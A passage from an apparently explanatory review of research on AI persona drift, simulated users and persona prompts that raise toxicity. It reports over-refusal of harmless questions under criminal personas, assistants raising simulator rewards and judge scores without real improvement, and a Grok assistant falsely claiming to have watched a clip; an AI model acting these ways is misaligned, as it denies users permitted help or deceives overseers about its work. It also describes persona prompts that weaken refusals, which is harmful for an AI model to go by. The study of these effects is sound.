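Fifteen heartbeats weakened the persona no more than one did, so this is not the gradual dilution that Li and colleagues measured. Restoring the persona also worked immediately. In five sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party on one turn, the software restored the persona, and the agent spoke as Paul on the next turn.

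The agent did not always fail when the persona was lost from its system prompt. In 20 sessions where it had just had a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul, it never treated Paul as someone else, so a conversation can evidently maintain a persona for a while. After a single heartbeat, which reveals little about Paul, the agent tended to speak as Claude. The conversation differed from the heartbeats both in who was writing and in how much it revealed about Paul, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

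### Agents that seem to have recovered

After each failure, the researcher corrected the agent as the original user had done. Only 13 of 37 agents then resumed normal conversation. One of the others treated the correction as something that did not concern it, calling it "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul".

Most of the agents that recovered had still not become Paul again. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked "who am I talking to right now?" of both recovered agents and agents whose persona had been in place throughout. Of the 18 recovered agents, one answered as Paul and 17 as Claude. All 17 agents in the other group answered as Paul, typically adding that Paul ran on Opus 4.5.

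These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro adopted after the original one led to disagreements over answers that mention both names. The original scheme gives much the same result, with 0 of 18 recovered agents and 15 of 17 others identifying as Paul.

Leaving Paul's name out of the human's greeting had a similar effect. None of ten agents without the persona behaved strangely, and all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. The greeting by name had exposed a change that had already happened.

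Fraile Navarro concludes that a persona can be *represented* in a conversation without being *enacted*, so the model can know about Paul without speaking as Paul. A simpler explanation is that developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the rest of the conversation. Once the persona was no longer in the system prompt, the prompt and the old messages conflicted over who the agent was. The model usually followed the prompt, so on this reading "I'm Claude" was the right answer.

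The study also can't fully show that the model was returning to the character it learned in post-training, because the software's prompt also pointed towards Claude. Repeating the test with a system prompt that names no character, or names a different one, would help. Fraile Navarro tested only one model in one piece of software, and the heartbeats came in quick succession rather than over days.

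Still, another user of the same agent software, OpenClaw, reported the same fault three months later, and the software's developers now include the persona on every turn by default. Users might never have noticed the fault, because the old version would have silently discarded 9 of the 37 failed replies and removed the telltale heartbeat code from 19 others before showing them.

### Companions over months

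An agent that changes identity unnoticed is particularly worrying in a companion app, where people return to the same character for months and may become attached to it. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) examines persona collapse and behavioural drift in such companions. A companion can lose its manner, its name or its knowledge of what the user has told it, and it may lose some of these but keep others.

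A companion's self-description and its behavior are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The transcripts of Fraile Navarro's recovered agents looked like normal conversation, but a direct question showed that most of them were no longer Paul. A questionnaire could also mislead, because an agent might correctly describe itself as a cheerful friend called Paul and then answer the next message like a customer service representative. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their agents about London and checking whether the answer was in French, rather than asking whether they were following the instructions.

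It can be hard for a user to notice that an AI companion has lost their shared history. The companion could still give a sensible answer to any message that doesn't depend on earlier conversations, and the user might find out only when they mention, say, a sister's illness from the month before.

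## Models that play the human user

Companion chatbots and booking agents normally talk to people, but recruiting people for thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second model play the user. A simulated user can make the same request to twenty versions of an assistant. It can also describe a crisis, so researchers can test the assistant's response without involving a person who is actually in crisis.

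Some developers use simulated users to test whether an assistant can do a job, such as changing a flight. Others use them to look for harmful behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a set of tools for this second kind of test. A researcher gives an auditor model a short instruction, called a seed. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that the seed can be one paragraph, for example about flattery during a manic episode. From this, the auditor invents the user, drafts the tested model's system prompt and carries on the conversation. It can also fake tool results and return to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so some of the evidence about those models' character comes from conversations with an invented user.

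### From a goal to a score

A third use is to produce conversations for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A model read each conversation and summarised what the person wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. They gave this goal only to the simulated user, so the assistant had to work it out from the messages.

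In the simplest version, Qwen2.5 14B was told to role-play a human user without being too detailed, and it wrote the opening message itself. In another version, the opening message came from a real WildChat user and the simulator wrote the rest. Another added a random persona, such as an impatient person who expects fast answers.

The simulator and the assistant then took turns until the simulator produced an end marker or each side had written five messages, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two model judges read the whole conversation and the user's goal, then scored the assistant from 0 to 10. The average score was the assistant's reward in reinforcement learning.

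Suh and colleagues also built a simulator by training the same Qwen model to predict the human side of WildChat. They trained one copy of a small assistant with each simulator, kept everything else the same, and asked 283 people to compare some of the results. People preferred the assistant trained with the simplest role-player to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58% of the time.

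The more realistic role-players did help on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The win rate against the original assistant rose from 55% with the simplest role-player to 60% with real openings and 61% with personas, but it reached 68% with the simulator trained on human messages. The simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing. There was no clear difference in maths or coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of the user.

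The assistant trained with the simplest role-player earned higher and higher rewards during training as it got better at satisfying its simulated user, but it did not become noticeably better at talking to people.

### Polite, wordy and slow to leave

Post-training teaches a chat model to act as the assistant, so it makes an odd user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The model received only a general description of the user's goal, so it had to choose the wording and when to reveal the details. It also learned to produce an end marker after the assistant's last message, since real users usually stop replying without saying goodbye.

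The resulting model, UserLM-8b, was much better at being a user than GPT-4o with a carefully written prompt:

| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (0–100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71% | 95% | – |
| Average rating of first messages as human-written | 3% | 80% | 90% |

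In the role test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually tried to answer, even though it was playing the user. This resembles the echoing in which customer agents started to act as the hotel. The test is rather leading, though, and without a human baseline we don't know how many people would have guessed too.

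Training also worked better from Llama's base model than from its chat version, perhaps because post-training gives the chat version an assistant character that it then has to unlearn.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve coding and maths problems for different simulated users. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower score as more realistic. But UserLM-8b added requirements that weren't in the original task 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and it needed filters to catch errors caused by its small size. Part of the drop may therefore come from UserLM-8b's flaws as a simulator rather than its realism.

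In comparisons from 2026, prompted simulators were consistently too easy to deal with. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulators the tasks from 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 418 for GPT-4o mini and 659 for GPT-5.2. With a persona tailored to the task, GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102. The simulated users also expressed more joy, gave far more praise, and often talked about their invented relationships and plans.

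UserLM-8b was closest to real users overall, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, its training data. It wrote only 90 words per conversation, probably in part because the researchers rejected any message longer than 25 words. They also made all the simulators continue until the fourth turn and stopped them after the tenth, so the results are little help in predicting when a simulated user would choose to leave.

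Telling a simulator to be brief does not seem to be enough to make it write like a real user. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The researchers tried a terse instruction, repeated revisions of the prompt and examples of real messages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

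*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators playing the same customers in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained, whereas people wrote things like "This is ridiculous." The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

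UserLM-8b scored 62 on a 100-point index of resemblance to people, compared with 71 for GPT-4o and 76 for the best simulator. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent instead of a customer. Learning how people write to ChatGPT evidently doesn't prepare a model to play a customer with detailed instructions. The human participants were also acting, and someone whose flight had really been cancelled would probably be less polite.

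Simulated users don't always make a task easier than real users do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, chosen according to how often GPT-4o had completed them with a simulated customer. On tasks that GPT-4o had failed all five times, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. Some of that difference is probably luck, since five attempts are not many. But on tasks it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39% of participants, which is harder to explain by chance.

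The success rate also varied with the customer's dialect. It was 51% for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulations predicted the second group's results less accurately.

### Training a simulated person to stay in character

Models that simulate users also drift out of their roles. A model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist, and a model playing a student can be persuaded to adopt a different way of learning. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to stay in its role.

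They measured consistency in three ways, each with a model judge that answers 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The main measure compares every message with the persona in the prompt:

C = (J(P, r₁) + J(P, r₂) + … + J(P, r_T)) / T

Here P is the persona, r₁ to r_T are the simulated user's messages, and J is the judge's verdict. If 8 of 10 messages fit the persona, C is 0.8. Another measure compares each message with all the earlier ones, and a single contradiction gives a 0. For the last measure, the judge checks whether the conversation and the persona imply the same answers to questions such as how the patient feels in crowds. A patient who is supposed to dread crowds could start looking forward to a party without contradicting any earlier message, but would fail this check.

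Abdulhai and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and used only the main measure as the reward. The judge scored each message separately. The therapist, teacher or chat partner on the other side did not change during training.

Consistency with the persona rose by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it stayed high in longer conversations. According to the paper's abstract, inconsistency fell by "over 55%", which is a different quantity. The untrained model scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82 on these tasks in an earlier comparison. If those are the right starting points, the final scores are about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99, and inconsistency fell by roughly 95%, 72% and 96%.

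The same measure was both the reward and the final test, so the model may partly have learned to get high scores from the judge. The judge's verdicts about the persona matched people's in 75–90% of cases, depending on the task. People also checked ten conversations from the trained model.

A consistent simulated patient may still be unrealistic. Real people change their minds and sometimes feel better after talking to someone, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize this. Still, an overly consistent simulated user could be useful in tests of persona drift, because it is less likely to drift along with the model being tested.

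### An office worker who couldn't leave

The small team that compared self-conversations in February 2026 also had one copy of a model play a user. They expected this to prevent the usual strange endings, because the other copy would be in something like a normal conversation.

The Grok conversation began well, with a "user" who was bored at work asking for help with Excel pivot tables and the assistant offering tips. Several turns later, both were writing in capitals and emoji about fantasy football, beer, synthwave and boss fights in the video game Elden Ring. The assistant also claimed to have watched a video clip that the user had supposedly sent.

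The office worker Claude played was calmer but kept prolonging its goodbye. It said it was leaving, exchanged hearts with the assistant, remarked that it hadn't known AIs could send hugs, and said goodbye again. After more hearts, it described the laptop closing, whereas a real office worker would have just closed it.

The role gave the model a topic and a reason to end the conversation, but the same model was writing both sides. An end marker might have helped the copy of Claude playing the user, though GPT-4o hardly ever used one at the right moment. The team published excerpts but no counts, so we don't know how typical these two conversations are.

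### Finding out which model drifted

Grok's transcript doesn't show what Grok would do with a real office worker. The assistant might have shouted about football with anybody, or the simulated user might have led it to do so. Perhaps neither would have escalated with a calmer partner.

Replacing one side of the conversation at a time can help show where the escalation comes from. If Grok as the assistant escalates with several different simulators, and other assistants stay calm with Grok's office worker, the assistant is probably responsible. If different assistants escalate with Grok's office worker, the simulator is probably responsible. If the escalation appears only when Grok plays both roles, it comes from the combination. The Assistant Axis study used three simulators for its long conversations, so its results depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

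The choice of simulator can considerably affect an agent's measured success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76%. Even when several simulators give similar results, they can all be wrong, for example because they are all too polite.

The same simulator can play a different user in each conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the simulator may play him as a serious athlete with that coach and as someone less active with the other. A difference in his satisfaction could then be due to the change in the man rather than the coach.

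To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something that the conversation could not have changed, and compare the answers:

D = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |P₁(answer) − P₂(answer)|

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of users who give that answer after talking to each assistant. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 70% of the users say they played a sport at school after talking to the technical coach, but only 40% after talking to the other. Then D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. It should be close to 0, apart from chance differences in small samples, because talking to a coach can't change whether someone played a sport at school. Writing the missing facts into the persona reduces the problem, but mainly when they are relevant to what the experiment is testing.

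People can also read the transcripts and look for mistakes by the simulated user. Reviewers for *τ²-Bench* (2025) found error rates of 40% in retail tasks and 47% in airline tasks, and 12–13% were serious enough to prevent success. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), only 4 of 194 conversations contained such a serious error. These reviews show whether a simulator followed its script, but a simulator can do that perfectly without behaving like a real customer.

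A simulated user can hide the failure that a test is meant to detect. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) examines whether agents keep track of changing requests. Its simulated users passed a review in which 96% of sampled messages were faithful to the script. But when the users repeated their complete final request near the end, the measured effect of the changes disappeared. Similarly, a simulated user who keeps calling a companion Paul may prevent the persona drift that researchers want to measure.

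An evaluation can replay recorded human messages instead of using a model to simulate the user. WildBench gives the tested model a real conversation up to the user's last message and asks only for the next reply. But another model wrote the earlier replies, so the conversation already reflects that model's character when the tested model joins it. If the tested model writes all the replies itself, the recorded user messages may soon respond to things it never wrote.

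Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers making claims about real users test widely with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. In research on persona drift, that smaller set would need to include long conversations, which are the most expensive to run with people.

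## How persona prompts change tone and offensive content

Simulated users work because a few lines in a system prompt can make a model write like an impatient traveller or a depressed patient. Such prompts can also make a model rude. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT became several times more offensive when they told it to speak as certain people, and much of the later work builds on their experiment. Newer results are more mixed. Some personas make a model insulting, one made several models refuse harmless questions, and models are rather bad at playing villains.

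### ChatGPT in ninety voices

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, in March 2023. The system prompt told the model to speak exactly like the persona and copy their style and vocabulary. Sixty-nine of the personas were historical figures: 15 dictators, 30 other politicians, 12 journalists, six businesspeople and six athletes. Twelve paired an ordinary name with a country, such as Yumi from Japan. The other nine were only short descriptions, such as "a good person" or "a nasty person".

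The model then had to comment on targets that included countries, religions, races, professions and sexual orientations, as well as innocuous words like "singing" and "cheerful". (The paper gives the number of targets as 123 in its table and 128 in its text.) The researchers worded the request in six ways, from asking for something good to asking for something toxic, but most of their results come from requests for something negative. They collected five replies for each pair of persona and target.

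In a second test, each persona completed 2,000 unfinished phrases from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. The phrases came in equal numbers from ten bands, ranging from mild to very offensive.

They scored the texts with the Perspective API, an automatic service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. For each persona and target, Deshpande and colleagues kept only the highest score:

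T = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, t₅)

They also measured how often the model answered requests for something toxic. They counted a reply as a refusal if, for example, it began with an apology or mentioned being a language model.

| Persona | Toxicity of comments on targets | Toxic requests answered | Toxicity of completed phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
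| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

The paper's main finding is that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic, raising its toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.64. The persona that produced this increase was described only as terrible. Toxicity increased by a factor of three to four for dictators, and businesspeople were not much more toxic than the default.

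Keeping the highest of five scores also overstates how offensive a typical reply is. If, hypothetically, one reply in ten were very offensive, the chance of at least one very offensive reply in five would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A persona that rarely refuses also gives more replies to take the maximum from. At the rates in the table, five toxic requests would produce on average 4.8 answers from "a bad person" and fewer than one from the default model, so part of the sixfold gap could come from taking the maximum.

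### Who insulted whom

Historical figures of the same type differed a lot. Among male politicians, Richard Nixon scored 0.35, Winston Churchill 0.23 and Nelson Mandela 0.13. Differences between larger groups were small. Male personas averaged 0.26 and female personas 0.22, while Republicans averaged 0.27 and Democrats 0.25. Conservative and liberal journalists scored almost the same.

To see whether ChatGPT was acting out a persona's reputation, Deshpande and colleagues asked it how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad". It often declined to answer, so they asked an older OpenAI model instead. The probability it gave for "bad" had a correlation of 0.7 with the persona's toxicity.

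Scores also varied with the group being discussed. Averaged over all personas, comments about sexual orientations scored 0.33 and comments about races 0.22. Bisexual and asexual people were treated worse than heterosexual people, as we might expect from online abuse, but some other results went the opposite way. Comments about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 and comments about Africans 0.10, and men were treated worse than women. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the human feedback used in post-training protected some groups better than others, though they didn't test this.

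They are especially worried about neutral requests, where the user asks for nothing hostile. More than 8% of the replies to these requests still scored above 0.5. But seven of the 90 personas, or nearly 8%, were people described with words such as "bad", "hateful" and "nasty". These seven could have produced most of the offensive replies, and the risk from an ordinary persona would then be much smaller than the overall figure suggests.

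### What a persona adds to an answer

Suppose someone asks a model what cyclists are like. Three personas might answer as follows (the answers are invented):

| Persona | Answer |
|---|---|
| A retired sailor | "Hardy souls. Out in a headwind before breakfast and never a grumble." |
| A taxi driver | "They go through red lights and then they shout at me." |
| A nasty person | "Smug, slow and always in the way." |

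The assistant character would probably have said that cyclists are a varied group. The sailor's answer differs mostly in vocabulary. The taxi driver expresses an opinion that wasn't in the prompt, which the model got from a stereotype of taxi drivers. The nasty person insults a whole group, which the assistant would normally refuse to do. Real personas often do several of these things at once, and a toxicity score combines them into one number.

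Vocabulary is probably not the main cause of the 2023 result. The personas had to copy a person's way of speaking in both tests, but the gap between Nixon and Mandela almost disappeared when they were completing phrases (0.13 and 0.11). If Nixon's manner of speech were the main cause, the gap should have appeared there too. This evidence is only suggestive, because completing a phrase leaves less room for style.

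The historical figures' scores closely followed their reputations, so opinions attributed to the figures are a better explanation for those scores. Newer models also attribute unpleasant values to unpleasant characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 fill in a moral questionnaire while playing eight toxic characters. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness, even when they scored the maximum on loyalty, authority or purity.

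Stereotypes can affect a model's abilities as well as its opinions. Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that models scored worse on reasoning tasks when they spoke as members of certain demographic groups. One model apologised that, as a physically disabled person, it couldn't do mathematical calculations. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had already used ordinary-language prompts to measure stereotypes. A persona may also become a caricature that keeps returning to one defining trait. For example, a model playing a disabled accountant might mention the disability in every answer about tax. Even if each answer were polite, this would be a poor imitation of a person.

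Fewer refusals may have the largest effect. How much offensive text a user sees depends on how often the model answers, as well as on how offensive the answers are. A model that answers 96% of toxic requests instead of 13% gives about seven times as many answers, even if their content stays the same.

### Newer models, in Chinese

The original study used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now obsolete. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) repeated much of the experiment on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan. They translated the 2023 personas into Chinese, left out some that were culturally inappropriate, and asked the models to comment on 240 social groups. They collected three replies to each request, over 1.4 million texts in total.

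The typical reply was mild. Median toxicity was about 0.04 for Qwen and 0.08 for Hunyuan, no matter how hostile the request was. DeepSeek's median rose to 0.14 when the request was for something toxic, and Ernie's rose from below 0.03 to about 0.1 once the request was negative.

Unpleasant personas still had a large relative effect. Liu and colleagues divided the toxicity of each persona's comments on a group by the toxicity of the default model's comments on the same group:

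r = toxicity with the persona / toxicity without it

The median ratio was about 9.4 for Qwen as a hateful person and above 10 for DeepSeek as a nasty one, compared with a sixfold increase in ChatGPT. The ratio exceeded 40 for some combinations of persona and group. Hunyuan changed much less. But a ratio can be large when the default score is close to zero. An increase from 0.01 to 0.1 is tenfold, but a comment that scores 0.1 is still mild. The results therefore show that personas still affected models of about 2025, but not that these models were worse than ChatGPT had been.

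Liu and colleagues also report that refusals became rarer when they repeated a request. Over ten attempts, Qwen's refusal rate fell from about 30% to below 20% and Ernie's from 20% to about 8%. Each attempt was a separate request, and the model had no record of the others, so it was not giving in to repeated asking. The decline may come from how the study counted refusals. In the main analysis, a request counted as refused only if the model refused it every time, and that share can fall but not rise as attempts are added.

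When refusal rates differed clearly between male and female personas, the models refused more often when speaking as women. A persona prompt can therefore change the refusal rate for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the character is.

### Rating offensive posts

A persona can also change what a model labels as offensive. This is separate from what the model writes, because a character who never swears might still find other people's swearing funny. Changes in labeling matter to companies that use models to moderate posts and to researchers who use models as judges.

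Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They also used 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" to measure how much the answers change when only the wording does. With each persona, the models rated 626 tweets from 1 to 5, once for offensiveness and once for racism.

The personas changed the ratings in every model, generally by more than the rewordings did. The oddest result was that GPT-3.5 as a comedian rated the tweets much less offensive and less racist than any other persona did.

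Luz de Araujo and Roth then compared the personas with 184 people who had rated the same tweets. People with more racist beliefs tended to rate tweets against black people as less offensive, and tweets written in African-American English as more offensive. The personas' ratings were more like people's than chance would explain. But in most models, a persona's racist beliefs affected its ratings of both kinds of tweet in much the same way, so racist personas are a poor guide to how racist people judge such tweets.

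Few personas expressed strongly racist beliefs. The main exceptions were GPT-3.5's personas of Mussolini, Hitler and a person with a fascist ideology, which all scored above 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire.

Refusal rates varied erratically between personas. Google's Gemma 7B refused 29% of requests when playing a "black person" but 3% when playing an "african-american person". On the questionnaires, GPT-4 refused between 23% and 98% of the time depending on which politician it was playing, although the reason it gave, that it couldn't answer as a real person, applied equally to all of them. All seven models are now old, so the exact rates no longer matter much, but two descriptions of the same person may not be interchangeable in later experiments either.

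Personas can also be useful in moderation. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) used them to predict which posts a particular group would find offensive. This usually improved the predictions, and it helped models that don't reason before answering more than those that do. Liu and colleagues reran the 1,000 requests that had led to Qwen's most toxic replies and had a second model criticise each answer so that Qwen could revise it. The replies became much less toxic without retraining.

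### A tax evader who refuses

Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a criminal persona made models from 2025 and 2026 give fewer dangerous answers, so a bad character does not always weaken a model's refusals. Besides the AI agent and the philosopher, they tested a tax accountant and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, using one sentence for each persona. They then gave the models the same requests for hazardous information as after the self-conversations, along with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

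The AI agent and the philosopher hardly changed the share of safe answers. The honest accountant raised it moderately and the tax evader raised it sharply. But the tax evader also refused many more of the harmless questions, and the honest accountant refused somewhat more. To allow for this, Lopez-Sola and colleagues averaged two rates:

A = (harmful requests answered safely + harmless requests not refused) / 2

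Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persona raises the first rate from 50% to 80% and lowers the second from 95% to 65%. A stays at 72.5% because the model has become more reluctant in general but no better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

It is unclear why the tax evader persona is so cautious. The mention of a crime may make the model more likely to treat whatever follows as harmful. The persona may also be too narrow, since neither accountant has an obvious reason to answer a question about chemistry or computers. This narrowness would fit the honest accountant's extra refusals, but the tax evader's larger increase suggests that the crime matters too. Unusual system prompts don't always add many refusals of harmless questions. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion added few, and it also made answers much safer.

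This comparison of refusals covers only DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3. The researchers left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because they gave safe answers over 90% of the time without a persona. It would be interesting to test whether a persona makes these stronger models less safe, but a tax evader is too mild a character for that test.

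Sonnet 4.5 refused to play an accountant who helps people evade taxes. When the researchers gave it a questionnaire about its view of the world, it objected in all 173 recorded attempts that it was not that character. It answered every item as the philosopher, the AI agent and the honest accountant, so it was rejecting this one character and not role-play in general.

Personas with no criminal description may be kinder than the people they represent. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared human participants with matching personas played by Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models. Both the participants and the personas read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. When the doctor reported it, the personas were less likely than people to think he wanted to harm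 his colleague, and more likely to think he cared about others.

Wu and Shi also asked Gemma to explain, in its own words, why an employee in a similar story had acted as he did. Gemma mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5–16.3% for people. When the story included a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to 55–93%. This result concerns judgments of motive, not offensive language, but it may help explain the 2023 results. A model seems to assume good intentions until the prompt supplies bad ones, which is all the persona "a terrible person" does.

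### Villains who shout too much

Writers might want a model to be nastier than it is. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 versions of leading models play 800 fictional characters, split evenly among moral heroes (such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*), good people with flaws, egoists and villains. In the prompt, they described the character and the scene and told the model it was an expert actor.

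A model judge looked for moments when the character acted out of character, and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. If a character speaks six times and makes three mistakes rated 3, 2 and 1, then S is 5 − 3 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 2.6. That is about what the average villain scored:

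| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral heroes | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores drop most from good characters to selfish ones, and only slightly more for villains. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and half-promises. Claude Opus 4.1 had the queen call the king an arrogant fool and the king threaten to send her back in pieces.

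Yi and colleagues think safety training is responsible because it discourages deceit more strongly than plain aggression. The scene fits this explanation, as do the traits for which villains lost the most points, which included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. But the paper's other figures fit less well. Heroes described as loyal lost more points for that trait (3.43 on average) than villains described as cruel lost for theirs (3.33), and safety training doesn't obviously discourage loyalty. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-V3 also played villains worse than Claude Opus 4.1 did, although Yi and colleagues single out the Claude models for their strong safety training. The models may instead struggle because many good villains are subtle, and subtle characters are harder to write.

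Letting the models reason first didn't help. Villains scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without it.

### When an insult is good acting

Sometimes the user should get offensive speech. Yi and colleagues' villains include Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king from *Game of Thrones*, and a model that makes him considerate to the crowd is playing him wrong. His insults are aimed at other fictional characters, and the reader knows who is speaking, so it's hard to see who is harmed.

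A fictional setting is a weaker defense for words that would do the same damage outside the story. A working recipe for a poison is as dangerous in a villain's speech as in a chemistry answer. An attack on a real religion can hurt real readers even if an invented character delivers it, though a novel about persecution may well need such a character. The defense depends partly on whether the speech serves the scene. The 2023 personas had a name and a real group to comment on but no scene, so their insults had little purpose beyond insulting the group.

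Personas based on real people raise another problem, because a model can attribute opinions to them that they never held. The 2023 Steve Jobs persona, for example, attacked the European Union at length. Deshpande and colleagues call such outputs potentially defamatory. Staying in character would not excuse them unless the character resembled the real person. Politeness can also misrepresent someone. A dictator persona that spoke respectfully about everybody would get an excellent toxicity score but teach a history student something false.

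It also matters who asked for the character. A novelist who requests a cruel king expects cruelty, but a pupil using a homework helper may not know that the company wrote a persona into the system prompt. Public posts, such as Grok's in July 2025, also reach people who never chose to talk to a chatbot. Because a sentence that is good acting in one product can be a serious failure in another, developers can't decide what to allow from the sentence alone.

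### What a toxicity score misses

The Perspective API scores sentences in isolation for how likely they are to drive people away, which has more to do with rudeness than with harm. Among the examples that Deshpande and colleagues print, Hunter S. Thompson swearing about small children scored 0.92, while a hateful person's attack on immigrants and gay rights scored 0.81. The shouting match between the queen and the king would probably also score higher than the manipulative version, even though the manipulative version shows more skilful villainy. The API might not flag dangerous instructions at all if they were worded politely.

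Deshpande and colleagues defend the service by saying that other researchers use it widely and that nobody could check half a million texts by hand. That is reasonable for comparing large groups of texts, as long as the groups don't differ in some other way that affects the score.

Dialect is one such difference. Automatic scorers are trained on human ratings, and in the data that Luz de Araujo and Roth used, people with racist beliefs rated African-American English as more offensive. A scorer trained on such ratings would rate a persona as more offensive because of its dialect. Muhammad Ali's persona scored about three times the default, but it used both insults and a lot of non-standard grammar, and the published score doesn't show how much each contributed.

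A model judge can take the story into account, as Yi and colleagues' judge did, but it also has a persona. If describing a model as a comedian changes what it rates as offensive, then the default assistant's ratings also reflect a particular persona. A judge that shares the tested model's training may even have learned the same idea of how a villain behaves. Human ratings of a sample would help, provided that the raters include people from the groups the texts are about.

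The request itself also affects the reply. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), some models, including Mistral 7B, gave toxic replies to toxic prompts more than 98% of the time without any persona. Mistral's post-trained version gave them less often. Researchers therefore have to give the model the same request with and without the persona, as Liu and colleagues did, before they can attribute a toxic reply to the persona.

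The choice of personas affects the averages just as much. Deshpande and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest most of theirs, and the resulting list included 15 dictators and six athletes. Few people who give a chatbot a persona want a dictator. Researchers would learn more about ordinary use by averaging over tutors, pirates and imaginary friends, and more about misuse by testing a separate list of malicious characters.

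Even a well-chosen list of personas tests only one way of creating a character if they are all set through system prompts. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) covers 25 personas in models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, and how often the models complied with harmful requests varied with the method used to instil the persona. A character that looks safe in a system prompt may be less safe when created another way.

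## What changes inside a model when its character drifts

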